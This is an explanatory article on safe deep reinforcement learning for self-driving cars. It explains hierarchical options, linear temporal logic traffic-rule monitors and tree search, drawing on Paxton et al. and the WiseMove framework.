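# Safe deep reinforcement learning for autonomous driving with options, temporal logic checks and Monte Carlo tree search

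## Why are learned driving policies hard to trust, and what does this design add?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward in future. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks. Researchers use it to train driving software in simulators, where a crash hurts nobody. The result is a policy, a mapping from situations to actions. Such a policy is hard to trust because nobody can tell from the network's weights what the car will do in a situation that never came up in training.

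One response is to surround the networks with structure that people can inspect. Paxton, Raman and colleagues (2017), at the self-driving car company Zoox and Johns Hopkins University, proposed such a design in *Combining Neural Networks and Tree Search for Task and Motion Planning*. Separate networks learn single manoeuvres, such as stopping or changing lane, and another network chooses among them. A program checks the car's behaviour against traffic rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. A tree search simulates possible futures before each choice. Lee, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2019), at the University of Waterloo in Canada, released *WiseMove*, an open-source framework with a similar architecture.

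### Where learning enters the planning stack

A self-driving car divides its decisions among several programs. *Design Space of Behaviour Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Ilievski, Sedwards and colleagues, 2019), also from Waterloo, distinguishes three layers of planning. The mission planner picks the sequence of roads, as a satellite navigation device does. The behaviour planner turns that route into discrete decisions to speed up, slow down or stop. The local planner computes a smooth trajectory that carries out each decision, avoids obstacles and stays within the vehicle's physical limits. A controller then operates the steering and pedals to follow the trajectory. All of this depends on perception, the software that turns camera, radar and laser signals into a description of the road that may be incomplete or wrong.

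The layers in the list overlap. If the behaviour planner chooses a lane change, that choice is of little use unless the local planner can find a safe trajectory, so the behaviour planner may first have to solve part of the local planner's problem.

Engineers can write the behaviour planner by hand, as the Waterloo group did. Its car used neural networks for perception but hand-coded rules for high-level decisions, which were based on simple facts such as "approaching the stop region" or "in the intersection". In August 2018 the car, a modified Lincoln sedan, passed a cumulative 100 km on public roads. The University of Waterloo (2018) reported a top speed of 35 km/h and stretches of up to two kilometres without intervention, with a driver always behind the wheel.

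According to Ilievski and colleagues, people can inspect hand-written rules and trace a decision back to the rule that produced it, but the number of rules and transitions grows quickly with the complexity of the traffic, and such systems often handle noisy input badly. They say learned logic generalises better across diverse scenarios but is opaque, which makes its safety hard to establish. They guessed that good planners would end up as hybrids, with programmed logic supervising learned modules. WiseMove is an attempt at such a hybrid, and its layers mirror the group's existing software. A high-level policy replaces the behaviour planner, and a set of low-level policies replaces the local planner and controller.

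### Reinforcement learning in outline

Reinforcement learning usually models driving as a Markov decision process, in which time runs in small steps, each a tenth of a second in Paxton and colleagues' simulator. At each step the world is in a *state*, which here includes the position, speed and heading of every vehicle. The car takes an *action*, here an acceleration and a rate of change of the steering angle. It receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the step was, and the world moves to its next state. A *policy* maps states to actions.

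The *return* of a drive is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted: a reward *k* steps ahead counts γᵏ times its size, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, for example, a crash ten seconds ahead enters the sum at about 37% of its full penalty. The *value function* V(s) is the return that a policy can expect on average from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. For the best possible policy, Q obeys the Bellman equation:

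Q(s, a) = E[reward + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible outcomes, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action after it.

A Markov decision process assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) objected that in traffic the next state also depends on other road users, whose behaviour need not have this property. Lee and colleagues use a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the car receives an observation instead of the state itself, although in their experiments the observation contains the position and speed of every vehicle.

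Both central designs use two training methods. One, the deep Q-network (DQN), is for choices from a short list. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced it on video games. The network takes the state as input and outputs an estimate of Q for each possible action, and the program normally picks the action with the highest estimate. Training draws random batches of past steps from a memory and moves each estimate towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation.

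Steering is continuous, so finding the best command would require a separate optimisation at every step. To avoid this, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, trained two networks together in a method called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). An "actor" outputs the control values directly, and a "critic" estimates their Q. Training shifts the actor's weights in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Paxton and colleagues and the WiseMove group use DDPG to learn the manoeuvres and DQN to learn which one to choose.

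Neither method is guaranteed to converge when it uses neural networks. When Lillicrap and colleagues trained DDPG on a car-racing game, some runs produced a policy that could complete a circuit, while others with the same settings learned nothing sensible. A decade later, *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed around 100 papers that use the driving simulator CARLA. More than 80% used methods that, like these two, learn from experience without a model of how the world responds, and the survey still lists safety guarantees among the open problems.

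### Why a crash penalty is not enough

Teaching a car to avoid crashes by subtracting a large number from the return whenever one happens causes problems. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explained why, using only the mean and variance of the return.

When training maximizes only the expected return, it can favour a policy that sometimes crashes over one that never does. For example, when a car is learning to overtake, a drive without a crash might earn a return between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car completes the move and how smoothly, while a drive with a crash earns −*r*. If crashes have probability *p*, they contribute −*pr* to the expected return. With *p* = 0.001 and *r* = 10, the crash penalty is ten times the largest ordinary return, but crashes contribute only −0.01. If a completed move earns 1 and an abandoned one −1, a cautious policy that never crashes but completes half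 a percentage point fewer of its moves has a lower expected return than the policy that crashes.

For the penalty to matter, then, *r* must be at least of order 1/*p*, which is 1,000 in this example. But a penalty of that size makes the return extremely noisy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive the bound

Var[R] ≥ *pr*² − (*pr* + 1 − *p*)²

where R is the return of a drive. With *p* = 0.001 and *r* = 1,000 the first term is 1,000 and the second is about 4, so the variance is at least about 996. Without crashes it could not exceed 1. In general, setting *r* = 1/*p* makes the leading term *pr*² equal to 1/*p*, so the rarer the crash, the noisier the quantity that training has to estimate.

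Estimating the mean return to within a standard error of 0.1 takes at most 100 drives if the variance is 1, but nearly 100,000 if it is 996. If the probability of a crash is one in 1,000 per drive, a batch of 1,000 drives has about a 37% chance of containing no crash, in which case the penalty does not affect the batch's returns, however large it is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a much smaller probability, around one in a billion, at which a learner would need a billion drives on average to encounter one crash. Subtracting a baseline from the return, a standard remedy for noisy training, does not help much here because the baseline is just as hard to estimate.

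Penalties used in practice are far smaller than 1/*p*. Paxton and colleagues cite the argument and agree that penalties for rare events must be large, but they set −200 for breaking a constraint and +200 for reaching a goal, a ratio of 1 rather than 1,000. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle, or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Penalties of this size can teach a network to stop crashing often, but by themselves they give it little incentive to avoid the last crash in a thousand if that means losing any progress. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), policies became more cautious as the collision penalty rose from 1 to 5 times the reward for arriving, but there was still a trade-off between safety and speed.

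Newer methods still have this problem. *SAFER* (2026) describes a planner that imagines future steps with a learned model. A collision affects the planner's return only through the reward at a single imagined step, and discounting shrinks that effect further. To address this, the system adds a separate network that predicts only whether a collision has happened by a given step, and training gives extra weight to the rare cases where one has.

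This argument has a gap because it applies only to a penalty that arrives with the crash. A designer can also grade every step, so that a car loses reward for getting into danger before it hits anything. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports that policies trained on such a dense reward learned to drive safely even with the crash penalty at zero, so a huge penalty is not the only way to produce caution. But as *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out, maximising expected reward, even a dense one, does not directly enforce a hard limit such as "never collide". In Paxton and colleagues' design, the step-by-step penalties also cover only speed, lane position and smoothness, not the distance to other cars.

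Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that hard constraints should be kept outside the learned part of the system. In their design, the learned part outputs only "desires", such as a target speed, a position across the lanes, and which vehicles to let go first. A conventional optimiser then finds the trajectory that best fits those desires, rejecting any that leaves the road or comes close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at about the same time. The protection therefore depends on how accurate those predictions are.

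Commercial practice has moved in a similar direction. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driver trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, with a separate onboard layer that verifies its trajectories. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and itself uses machine learning.

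### The design in one pass

Paxton and colleagues structure the learning by having the car choose from a short list of manoeuvres, called options. Each option has its own low-level policy, the network that turns the current state into acceleration and steering. This limits the car to behaviour that has a name and a purpose. It also makes learning easier, because noise in training grows with the number of steps between a decision and its outcome. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who used a related hierarchy, describe a difficult merge that lasts roughly 250 steps. Once the car has committed to a lane change, some of the remaining decisions can be learned from episodes of 20 to 30 steps.

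A monitor program checks the drive step by step against the traffic rules. One rule requires a car that has entered the stop region to stay there until it has stopped. When the car breaks a rule, the episode ends with a penalty, so the network receives a clear signal about violations that involve no crash.

Before the car commits to an option, the tree search simulates sequences of options several seconds ahead, with the same rule checks running inside the simulation. The high-level policy, the network that chooses among options, guides the search towards promising sequences. Lee and colleagues describe the learned policies as only approximately safe and rely on the search to make them safer. In their experiments, the search raised the success rate from about 90% to 98%.

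The search also makes rare crashes easier to detect because it simulates what could follow from the car's current situation. A crash may occur in only one in a thousand drives, but when a stationary car is straight ahead, the wrong option may lead to a crash in most simulations, so a few dozen are enough to reveal the danger. This works only if the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic.

This design gives up the conventional optimiser with hard constraints that the system of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues places between the networks and the wheels. A network produces the steering commands, and the monitor detects a violation only after the car, real or simulated, has broken a rule.

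Paxton and colleagues published no software, which is partly why WiseMove was created. It is more an open counterpart to their system than an exact copy. Anyone can install WiseMove and rerun its experiments.

### The crossing

Both groups test the design at the same kind of intersection, where two one-way roads cross, each with two lanes. Every vehicle must stop completely in a marked stop region before it enters. It may go when the intersection is clear and it has priority over the other waiting vehicles. In Paxton and colleagues' version, the lanes are 3 metres wide, the speed limit is 25 mph (about 40 km/h) and the simulated stretch of road is 90 metres long.

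In WiseMove, the policy controls one car, called the ego vehicle, which starts on the horizontal road. It must reach the far end without colliding or breaking a rule, and arrive no faster than the speed limit. Up to six other cars start at random places on either road. They may change lanes, but no car turns left or right. There are no pedestrians or cyclists. Paxton and colleagues add a harder variant in which a stopped car blocks the ego vehicle's lane.

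The other cars follow a fixed program that Paxton and colleagues call aggressive. They accelerate to the speed limit when nothing is in the way, keep a gap of 6 metres to the car in front, and never brake harder than 2 m/s². The ego vehicle's learned policies have the same braking limit, so at 25 mph the car needs about 31 metres to stop, a third of the stretch of road. The policies must therefore choose early between braking behind a stopped car and moving into the other lane.

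## How is driving divided into manoeuvres?

With options, one decision covers many control steps. For example, braking from 25 mph to a standstill at 2 m/s² takes 5.6 seconds, which involves 56 separate choices of acceleration but only a few choices of option.

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option by three parts:

- an initiation set, which contains the states where the option may start
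- a policy, which picks the actions while the option runs
- a termination condition, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state it reaches

One of their examples is opening a door. The option can start wherever there is a door, follows a policy of reaching for the knob and turning it, and ends when the door is open.

Lee and colleagues build WiseMove's manoeuvres on this definition. A logical precondition defines the initiation set, a neural network is the policy, and the termination condition is either true or false. The initiation set also limits the situations the network must handle. A policy for waiting at a stop line, for example, never has to handle a car that is approaching at full speed.

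### Decisions of different lengths

In an ordinary Markov decision process, every action lasts one step. Options last for varying numbers of steps, so a car that chooses only among options faces a *semi-Markov* decision process, in which the time between decisions varies. Sutton and colleagues prove that this holds for any Markov decision process with any fixed set of options. It holds because, once an option starts in a given state, its policy, its termination condition and the environment determine the probabilities of where it will end, how long it will take and how much reward the car will collect, regardless of what happened earlier.

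The current state does not show how long an option has been running. To allow timeouts, Sutton and colleagues therefore let an option's policy and termination condition depend on everything that has happened since the option started.

The theorem requires a fixed set of options. If the manoeuvre networks kept changing during training, the same option could lead from the same state to different places. Both groups avoid this by training the low-level policies before the high-level policy.

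To learn which option is best, the program keeps an estimate Q(s, o) of the return from starting option o in state s. When the option ends in state s′ after *d* steps, the program updates the estimate:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α · [r + γᵈ · max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

Here r is the discounted sum of the *d* rewards received during the option, the maximum is over the options o′ available in s′, and α is the step size, between 0 and 1. This differs from the one-step rule only in that r covers several steps and the discount factor γ is raised to the power *d*.

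Suppose γ is 0.99 and the car follows a slow vehicle for one second (*d* = 10 steps), losing one point per step for driving too slowly. After discounting, the ten penalties add up to −9.56. If the best next option has an estimated value of 100, it contributes 0.99¹⁰ × 100 = 90.44, and the target is 90.44 − 9.56 = 80.88. With an old estimate of 60 and a step size of 0.1, the new estimate is 60 + 0.1 × 20.88 = 62.09. An option that reached the same state in five steps, with the same penalty per step, would have a target of 90.20, so the quicker manoeuvre gets a higher target without any special bonus for speed.

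These estimates converge to the best values that the given options allow, under conditions like those for ordinary Q-learning. As with the one-step rule, this guarantee does not hold for neural networks.

### Two lists for one intersection

WiseMove has five options. Lee and colleagues write the preconditions in temporal logic, and in plain words they are:

| Option | What the car should do | Example of a precondition |
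|---|---|---|
| KeepLane | Drive on in its lane | None |
| Stop | Stop in the stop region | It has not yet stopped there |
| Wait | Wait in the stop region, then drive forward | It has stopped there and stays until it has the highest priority |
| Follow | Follow the vehicle ahead | There is a vehicle ahead |
| ChangeLane | Move to the other lane | It is neither in the stop region nor in the intersection |

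The high-level policy may choose only options whose preconditions hold. Each precondition begins with "always" in the original notation, so it should keep holding after the option starts. The precondition for Follow, for example, fails as soon as there is no vehicle ahead.

These conditions changed as the code developed. In an early change by Lee, *Successful low-level policies training except Wait maneuver*, KeepLane had the precondition that no vehicle is ahead. Lee (2019), in *Further improve Follow and make KeepLane default (available any time)*, made KeepLane available in every state, so the car always has at least one option. Lee (2018), in *Improve Wait and KeepLane, minor changes*, set Wait's target speed to zero until the car has the highest priority, and to the speed limit from then on.

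Paxton and colleagues divide the same kind of crossing into eight options. Default drives down a straight road and stops at the stop sign. Stop ends when the car has stopped in the stop region. Wait starts in the stop region while other cars have priority, and must bring the car through the intersection. Finish covers the road beyond the intersection. Left and Right succeed if the car moves entirely into the other lane within 21 metres. Follow and Pass both start with a car immediately ahead, but only Pass may leave the lane.

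Each of these options also has a formula that must hold as long as the option runs. For Wait, a car that has stopped in the stop region must afterwards be in either that region or the intersection.

The two lists divide driving differently. Paxton and colleagues' Default option includes stopping at the stop sign, which WiseMove handles with a separate Stop option, and their Pass option combines a lane change with overtaking another car. Several options can therefore suit the same situation, and the high-level policy has to learn which works best.

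### One crossing, second by second

A WiseMove option ends when the car breaks a rule, completes the manoeuvre, collides or runs out of time. A collision or a broken traffic rule also ends the whole drive. After a success or a timeout, the high-level policy chooses again. In the slides for a 2019 talk, Lee and colleagues limit each option to one second and the whole drive to 20 seconds.

The numbers in this example are made up but physically consistent, and the road is 90 metres long, like Paxton and colleagues'. The ego vehicle starts at 8 m/s, 36 metres before its stopping point, with no car ahead. A car on the cross road stops just before the ego vehicle does and so goes first.

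| Time | Option | What ends it | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | KeepLane, twice | Timeout each time | KeepLane, Stop, ChangeLane |
| 2–7 s | Stop, five times | Four timeouts, then success at a standstill | KeepLane, Wait |
| 7–12 s | Wait, five times | Timeout each time; the car pulls away at 11 s | KeepLane, Wait |
| 12–18.9 s | KeepLane, seven times | Six timeouts, then arrival at the far end | Nothing: the drive is over |

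The ego vehicle covers 16 metres in the first two seconds, then brakes at 1.6 m/s² and stops after another 20 metres. ChangeLane drops out of the list when the vehicle enters the stop region, and Stop drops out once it has stopped there. By 11 seconds the other car has crossed. The ego vehicle then accelerates at 2 m/s² to 10 m/s, which is below the speed limit, and reaches the end about a second before the drive times out.

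At 7 seconds the preconditions allow both Wait and KeepLane. Wait holds the car still, while KeepLane could drive it into the intersection before its turn, which would break a rule and end the drive. The preconditions rule out some mistakes, such as changing lane inside the intersection, but leave others for the high-level policy and the tree search to avoid.

The one-second timeout also means the car must often choose the same option several times to finish one manoeuvre. A lane change that uses the full 21 metres Paxton and colleagues allow takes 1.9 seconds at 25 mph, so the high-level policy has to choose ChangeLane twice in a row. After the first second, it could choose something else and leave the car between lanes. A longer timeout would avoid this, but a bad choice would last longer, and at 25 mph the car travels 11 metres every second.

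Sutton and colleagues offer another way out of a bad choice, called interruption. At every step, the program compares the value of continuing the current option with the value of choosing afresh, and switches if choosing afresh is better. They prove that with correct values this improves on running every option to its end. De Cooman and Suykens (2025), in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, tried interruption in small experiments on a simulated highway, and their cars often abandoned lane changes halfway. They suggest penalising the program for each interruption. Learned values are only estimates, so small errors could repeatedly change which choice looks better.

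### What the hierarchy gains

In the example drive, the high-level policy makes 19 choices, while the low-level policies issue 189 control commands at ten per second. The shorter sequence makes learning easier and helps a planner look further ahead. Sutton and colleagues show the benefit for planning in a small grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where a program calculates the value of every cell for reaching a goal in one of the hallways. When the program used single steps, accurate values spread from the goal by one cell per round of calculation, but when it used options that lead to the hallways, every cell had an accurate value after two rounds.

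Engineers can also train and test each manoeuvre separately. According to the guide in the WiseMove repository, training ChangeLane takes about 6 minutes on a desktop computer with a graphics card, and training all five options takes about 40 minutes. If one manoeuvre performs badly, engineers can retrain its network without changing the other four. The high-level policy may then need retraining too, because it has learned to work with the old version.

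Paxton and colleagues expected that learning to drive without this structure would take a more sophisticated training method and much more data. De Cooman and Suykens' results are less favourable to it. They compared four kinds of policy, with ten training runs each. The first controlled speed and position directly, without options. The second chose one option at a time, the third chose a pair of options for speed and lane, and the fourth chose a continuous speed and a lane option.

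The policy that chose one option at a time learned much more slowly than the one without options and may not have finished learning when training ended. The mixture of continuous speed and lane options earned the highest average reward in training. All four policies performed comparably in later tests, though the mixture and the policy without options appeared to do better in dense traffic.

The way the options were defined caused part of the difficulty. Each option changed either speed or lane, so a car that could run only one at a time held a constant speed while changing lane. Speed options worked in fixed steps of 2 m/s, which made the ride less smooth. WiseMove's manoeuvres do not have these limits, because each network controls both acceleration and steering. Still, the slow learning shows that adding options does not by itself make a driving task easier to learn.

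De Cooman and Suykens also value options because an observer can tell from the active option which manoeuvre the car is performing. With a single network that outputs only pedal and steering commands, the observer has to infer the manoeuvre from the car's movement.

### What a hand-chosen list costs

The best policy that uses only the listed options may be worse than the best policy overall. Sutton and colleagues show this by moving the goal in their grid from a hallway to the middle of a room. The hallway options always carry the program past the goal or stop short of it, so planning with them alone cannot completely solve the task. When the program learned by trial and error, it reached the goal only by chance while moving between hallways, and in the long run it did worse than a program that could take single steps.

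Adding the single steps to the list removes the limit, because the program can then do anything it could do without options. But a car that could choose any acceleration and steering command at any moment would lose much of the simplicity and readability that options are meant to provide. Paxton and colleagues accept the limit and write that their policy may not be optimal, only the best of its kind for the chosen set. Neither their list nor WiseMove's includes a manoeuvre for reversing or pulling over, so the high-level policy can't learn to do either when the situation calls for it, however long it is trained.

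People also have to write the list of manoeuvres, and Paxton and colleagues call the choice of the best set an open problem. Later research has tried to learn the set. Young and Sutton (2023), in *Iterative Option Discovery for Planning, by Planning*, train a set of policies so that in every state the program encounters, at least one of them matches what a search would recommend for some time ahead. *OptionZero* (2025) also plans with learned options. These methods remove the need to guess which manoeuvres will be useful, but a learned option does not come with a name such as "Wait" or a precondition taken from traffic law, and these are much of the reason for using options in driving.

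Even with a hand-written list, the name of an option describes only what its network was meant to learn. Lee had to add training conditions to stop the vehicle from standing still all the time. A car that never moves is not following the road, even if its display reads "KeepLane". Paxton and colleagues report that their low-level policies sometimes oscillate and that this needs further investigation.

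De Cooman and Suykens wrote the manoeuvres themselves, with built-in braking limits, and used learning only to choose among them. They say that their car will therefore never perform a manoeuvre outside the predefined ones. Its lane changes took about five seconds almost every time, whereas those of the policy without options varied widely in duration and were often too abrupt. In WiseMove and in Paxton and colleagues' system, a network produces the movement within each manoeuvre, so having a predefined list of manoeuvres doesn't give the same assurance.

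## How are traffic rules written in temporal logic and checked?

Both groups use linear temporal logic (LTL) for the traffic rules that their monitors check.

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues put German motorway rules into temporal logic. They point out that traffic law is not precise enough for a car to apply directly, so they worked out the details from the German Road Traffic Regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions.

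### A language for sequences of states

LTL starts from atomic propositions, basic statements such as `in_stop_region` that are true or false in each state. A drive then becomes a trace, a sequence of states in which some propositions hold and others do not. A formula describes the whole sequence. It joins propositions with `not`, `and`, `or` and `=>` ("if ... then"), and with four temporal operators, shown here in WiseMove's notation:

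| Formula | It holds at a given step if | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| `X p` | p holds at the next step | `X in_intersection`: the car will be in the intersection one step from now |
| `F p` | p holds now or at some later step | `F has_stopped_in_stop_region`: the car stops in the stop region sooner or later |
| `G p` | p holds now and at every later step | `G(not veh_ahead_too_close)`: the car never gets too close to the one ahead |
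| `p U q` | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that | `in_stop_region U has_stopped_in_stop_region`: the car stays in the stop region until it has stopped there |

The last operator, "until", needs the most care. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) says that a trace satisfies `p U q` if there is a number *i* such that q holds at step *i* and p holds at every step *j* < *i*, counting the present step as 0. The formula therefore holds if q is already true, whatever p is, and fails if q never becomes true. In English, someone told to wait until a friend arrives can obey even if the friend never comes, but in LTL that would break the rule.

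`F p` ("eventually p") is shorthand for `true U p`, and `G p` ("always p") for `not F not p`, meaning there is no step at which p fails.

### Safety and liveness

Paxton and colleagues distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. They differ in when a violation can be detected. A car that hits another violates a safety property at that step, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. A car that has not yet reached the far end of the road has not violated the liveness property "eventually arrives", however slowly it is driving, because it could still arrive.

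Many rules combine the two. A classic theorem, which Amjad and colleagues proved again with a computer-checked proof, says that every property of infinite traces is the combination of one safety property and one liveness property. Both central designs use this stop rule:

`G(in_stop_region => (in_stop_region U has_stopped_in_stop_region))`

The safety part of the stop rule forbids the car to leave the stop region before stopping there. The liveness part requires a car that enters the region to stop eventually. A car that crept through the region ever more slowly, without leaving or fully stopping, would break only the liveness part. No checker could identify the step where the violation occurred, and in practice the time limit on the drive has to handle this case.

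### One drive or all possible drives

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a 2026 survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, describes model checking as a search through every possible execution of a model. The search either confirms that all executions satisfy the rule or produces a counterexample. A monitor checks the rule against only one execution trace.

The design uses monitoring. Paxton and colleagues describe their checks under the heading "Model Checking", but they check sampled runs. One version of the guide in the WiseMove repository also uses the term "model-checking", while another uses a more accurate phrase.

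Model checking the whole system would be far harder. WiseMove describes each vehicle with five continuous numbers, two for its position and one each for heading, speed and steering angle, so seven vehicles need 35. Even if a model checker rounded each number to one of ten values, there would be 10³⁵ combinations, and the checker would also have to compute what the neural networks do in each.

A monitor avoids these problems because it needs only the trace the networks produce, not a model of the networks, but its conclusion is weaker. If a monitor finds no violation in 1,000 independent drives, the true violation rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The verdict also depends on whether the propositions are evaluated correctly, which on a real road depends on the sensors.

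### The stop rule, step by step

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, but a monitor has only the beginning of one to check. A three-valued version of the logic therefore gives the verdict "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the rule, "false" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise.

A monitor can check a rule by formula progression, which computes after each step what the rest of the drive must satisfy. For the rule `p U q`, if q holds now, the rule is satisfied. If only p holds, `p U q` must still hold from the next step on. If neither holds, the drive has broken the rule.

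Here is the stop rule applied to a short legal drive:

| Step | In stop region? | Has stopped there? | What the rest of the drive must satisfy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The car approaches | No | No | The stop rule | Open |
| 2. It enters the region, still rolling | Yes | No | The stop rule, and stay until stopped | Open |
| 3. It comes to a standstill | Yes | Yes | The stop rule | Open |
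| 4. It pulls away | Yes | Yes | The stop rule | Open |
| 5. It leaves the region | No | Yes | The stop rule | Open |

In the next drive, the car slows down but never stops:

| Step | In stop region? | Has stopped there? | What the rest of the drive must satisfy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The car approaches | No | No | The stop rule | Open |
| 2. It enters the region, still rolling | Yes | No | The stop rule, and stay until stopped | Open |
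| 3. It slows down | Yes | No | The stop rule, and stay until stopped | Open |
| 4. It leaves the region | No | No | Nothing can satisfy the rule any more | Violated |

Preventing the violation, instead of detecting it afterwards, would take a shield, a component that blocks a bad choice in advance.

The legal drive never gets the verdict "true", because the next state could always break the rule. The monitor has no model of the road, so it counts every sequence of true and false propositions as a possible future, including one in which the car is suddenly back in the stop region and has not stopped. This seems overcautious in this example, because the road is one-way and the car has already left the only stop region.

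Some researchers therefore divide the open verdict. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a four-valued logic in which a safety rule that the trace has not yet broken is "presumably true" and a goal that the trace has not yet reached is "presumably false".

The distinction matters when a simulation stops before the manoeuvre is over. If the simulated time runs out while the car is braking in the stop region, the car has broken the rule under the strong "until" defined above, applied to the finite trace as if it were complete, because it never stopped. A planner that used this version on short simulations would reject good braking. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) also defines a weak "until", which is satisfied if p holds to the end of the trace. The same drive passes under the weak version, while the three-valued verdict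 is still undecided.

### Two ways to build the checker

Paxton and colleagues translate each rule into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states. At each step it reads which propositions are true and moves to its next internal state. The stop rule needs only three:

- *Free*: the car has no unfinished duty to stop. The automaton moves to *Pending* if the car is in the stop region and has not stopped there.
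- *Pending*: the car must stay until it has stopped. The automaton returns to *Free* when the car stops, and moves to *Violated* if the car leaves first.
- *Violated*: the automaton stays here whatever the car does.

A Rabin automaton accepts or rejects an infinite trace based on which automaton states recur infinitely often. This one accepts a trace if it returns to *Free* infinitely often. It checks the liveness part of the rule by rejecting any trace that stays in *Pending* forever.

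Such automata can become very large. Paxton and colleagues give a size of 2 to the power 2ⁿ for *n* propositions, or 16 internal states for two propositions and 65,536 for four. The automata for short traffic rules are much smaller.

Because simulated drives end, they use a bounded-time semantics, a version of LTL's definitions for finite runs. They also work out in advance which groups of internal states are accepting and which are rejecting, so checking time grows linearly with the length of the run. In their pseudocode, a simulation ends as soon as the run fails to satisfy a rule. "Fails to satisfy" must mean a definite violation here, because if an unfinished "until" also counted, every simulation would end when the car entered the stop region.

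The automaton also serves as a memory. The penalty depends on whether a car stopped before entering the intersection, which its current position and speed do not show. The group therefore adds the automaton's internal state to the state of the Markov decision process. WiseMove stores similar information in the proposition `has_stopped_in_stop_region` and in a counter of how long each vehicle has been in the stop region.

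WiseMove's monitor takes each rule as a line of text. Lee and colleagues built it with Coco/R, which generates compilers from a grammar. The monitor updates its verdict with each new state without rereading the earlier ones. In a drive of 200 steps it reads 200 states, whereas a checker that restarted from the first state at every step would read 20,100. The difference matters because the checks run in the innermost loops of training and tree search.

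A monitor that works through formulas in this way cannot simply combine the verdicts on their parts. Before the drive begins, "the car stops at some point or moves at some point" is already true, although the verdict on each half is still open. "The car stops at some point or changes lane at some point" also has two open halves, but the verdict on the whole formula is open too. Amjad and colleagues proved that formula progression gives the right verdicts provided the program is good enough at simplifying the formula that remains.

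A monitor used in tree search must also handle searches that start in the middle of a drive and branch into many possible futures. Ulus splits each rule into a condition on the past and a requirement on the future. For example, if the car has entered the stop region and not yet stopped, it must stay there until it does. One monitor follows the real drive to determine which requirements apply, and others check each predicted future against them.

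Ulus reports that the monitoring library takes tens to hundreds of nanoseconds per state, and that a planner may generate thousands of futures with hundreds of states each. At 100 nanoseconds per state, checking 5,000 futures of 300 states against one rule takes 0.15 seconds, longer than the 0.1 seconds between control commands.

### How a missing bracket changes the right-of-way rule

A monitor checks the rule as written, which may differ from the rule its author had in mind. The right-of-way rule is a good example. Lee and colleagues print it as

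`G(not in_intersection U highest_priority)`

Paxton and colleagues combine it with the requirement that the intersection be clear. In WiseMove's notation, their version is

`G((in_intersection => intersection_is_clear) and not in_intersection U higher_priority)`

Neither puts brackets around the "until" part, so the meaning depends on operator precedence, the convention for which operator applies first. In arithmetic, for example, multiplication comes before addition.

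The grammar in the paper permits two readings of WiseMove's rule. If "not" applies first, the car must be outside the intersection until it has the highest priority. If "until" applies first, the rule becomes `G(not (in_intersection U highest_priority))`. Since an "until" formula is true whenever its second part is, a car would break this version as soon as it had the highest priority. WiseMove's cars do cross the intersection, so the program presumably uses the first reading.

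On that reading, the "always" requires the "until" to hold afresh at every step, including those when the car is already crossing. At those steps it can hold only if the car has the highest priority at that moment, so the car must keep its priority all the way across, not just when it enters. But WiseMove resets a car's waiting counter when it leaves the stop region. If priority depended on that counter alone, a car could break the rule even if it had waited its turn. Without the "always", the formula would only require the car to wait for its first turn, which is enough for a drive with one intersection.

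Software tools disagree about how to read the longer rule. According to TuLiP's *Specifications*, the documentation of a toolbox for temporal logic, "until" applies before "and". The car must then satisfy two separate requirements: to be in the intersection only when it is clear, and to wait for priority. LTSmin, a model checker, has a syntax for a related logic in which "until" applies last. With that convention the rule becomes

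`G(((in_intersection => intersection_is_clear) and not in_intersection) U higher_priority)`

Now every requirement before the "until" stops applying once the car has priority, so the car may drive into an occupied intersection. Tests on legal drives would not expose this mistake, because exposing it requires a trace in which a car with priority enters while another is still crossing.

A stray symbol can also change a formula's meaning. Paxton and colleagues appear to define "eventually p" as `not True U p`, which means either "p holds now" or "p never holds", depending on precedence. The `not` is probably a misprint, because their explanation in words is correct.

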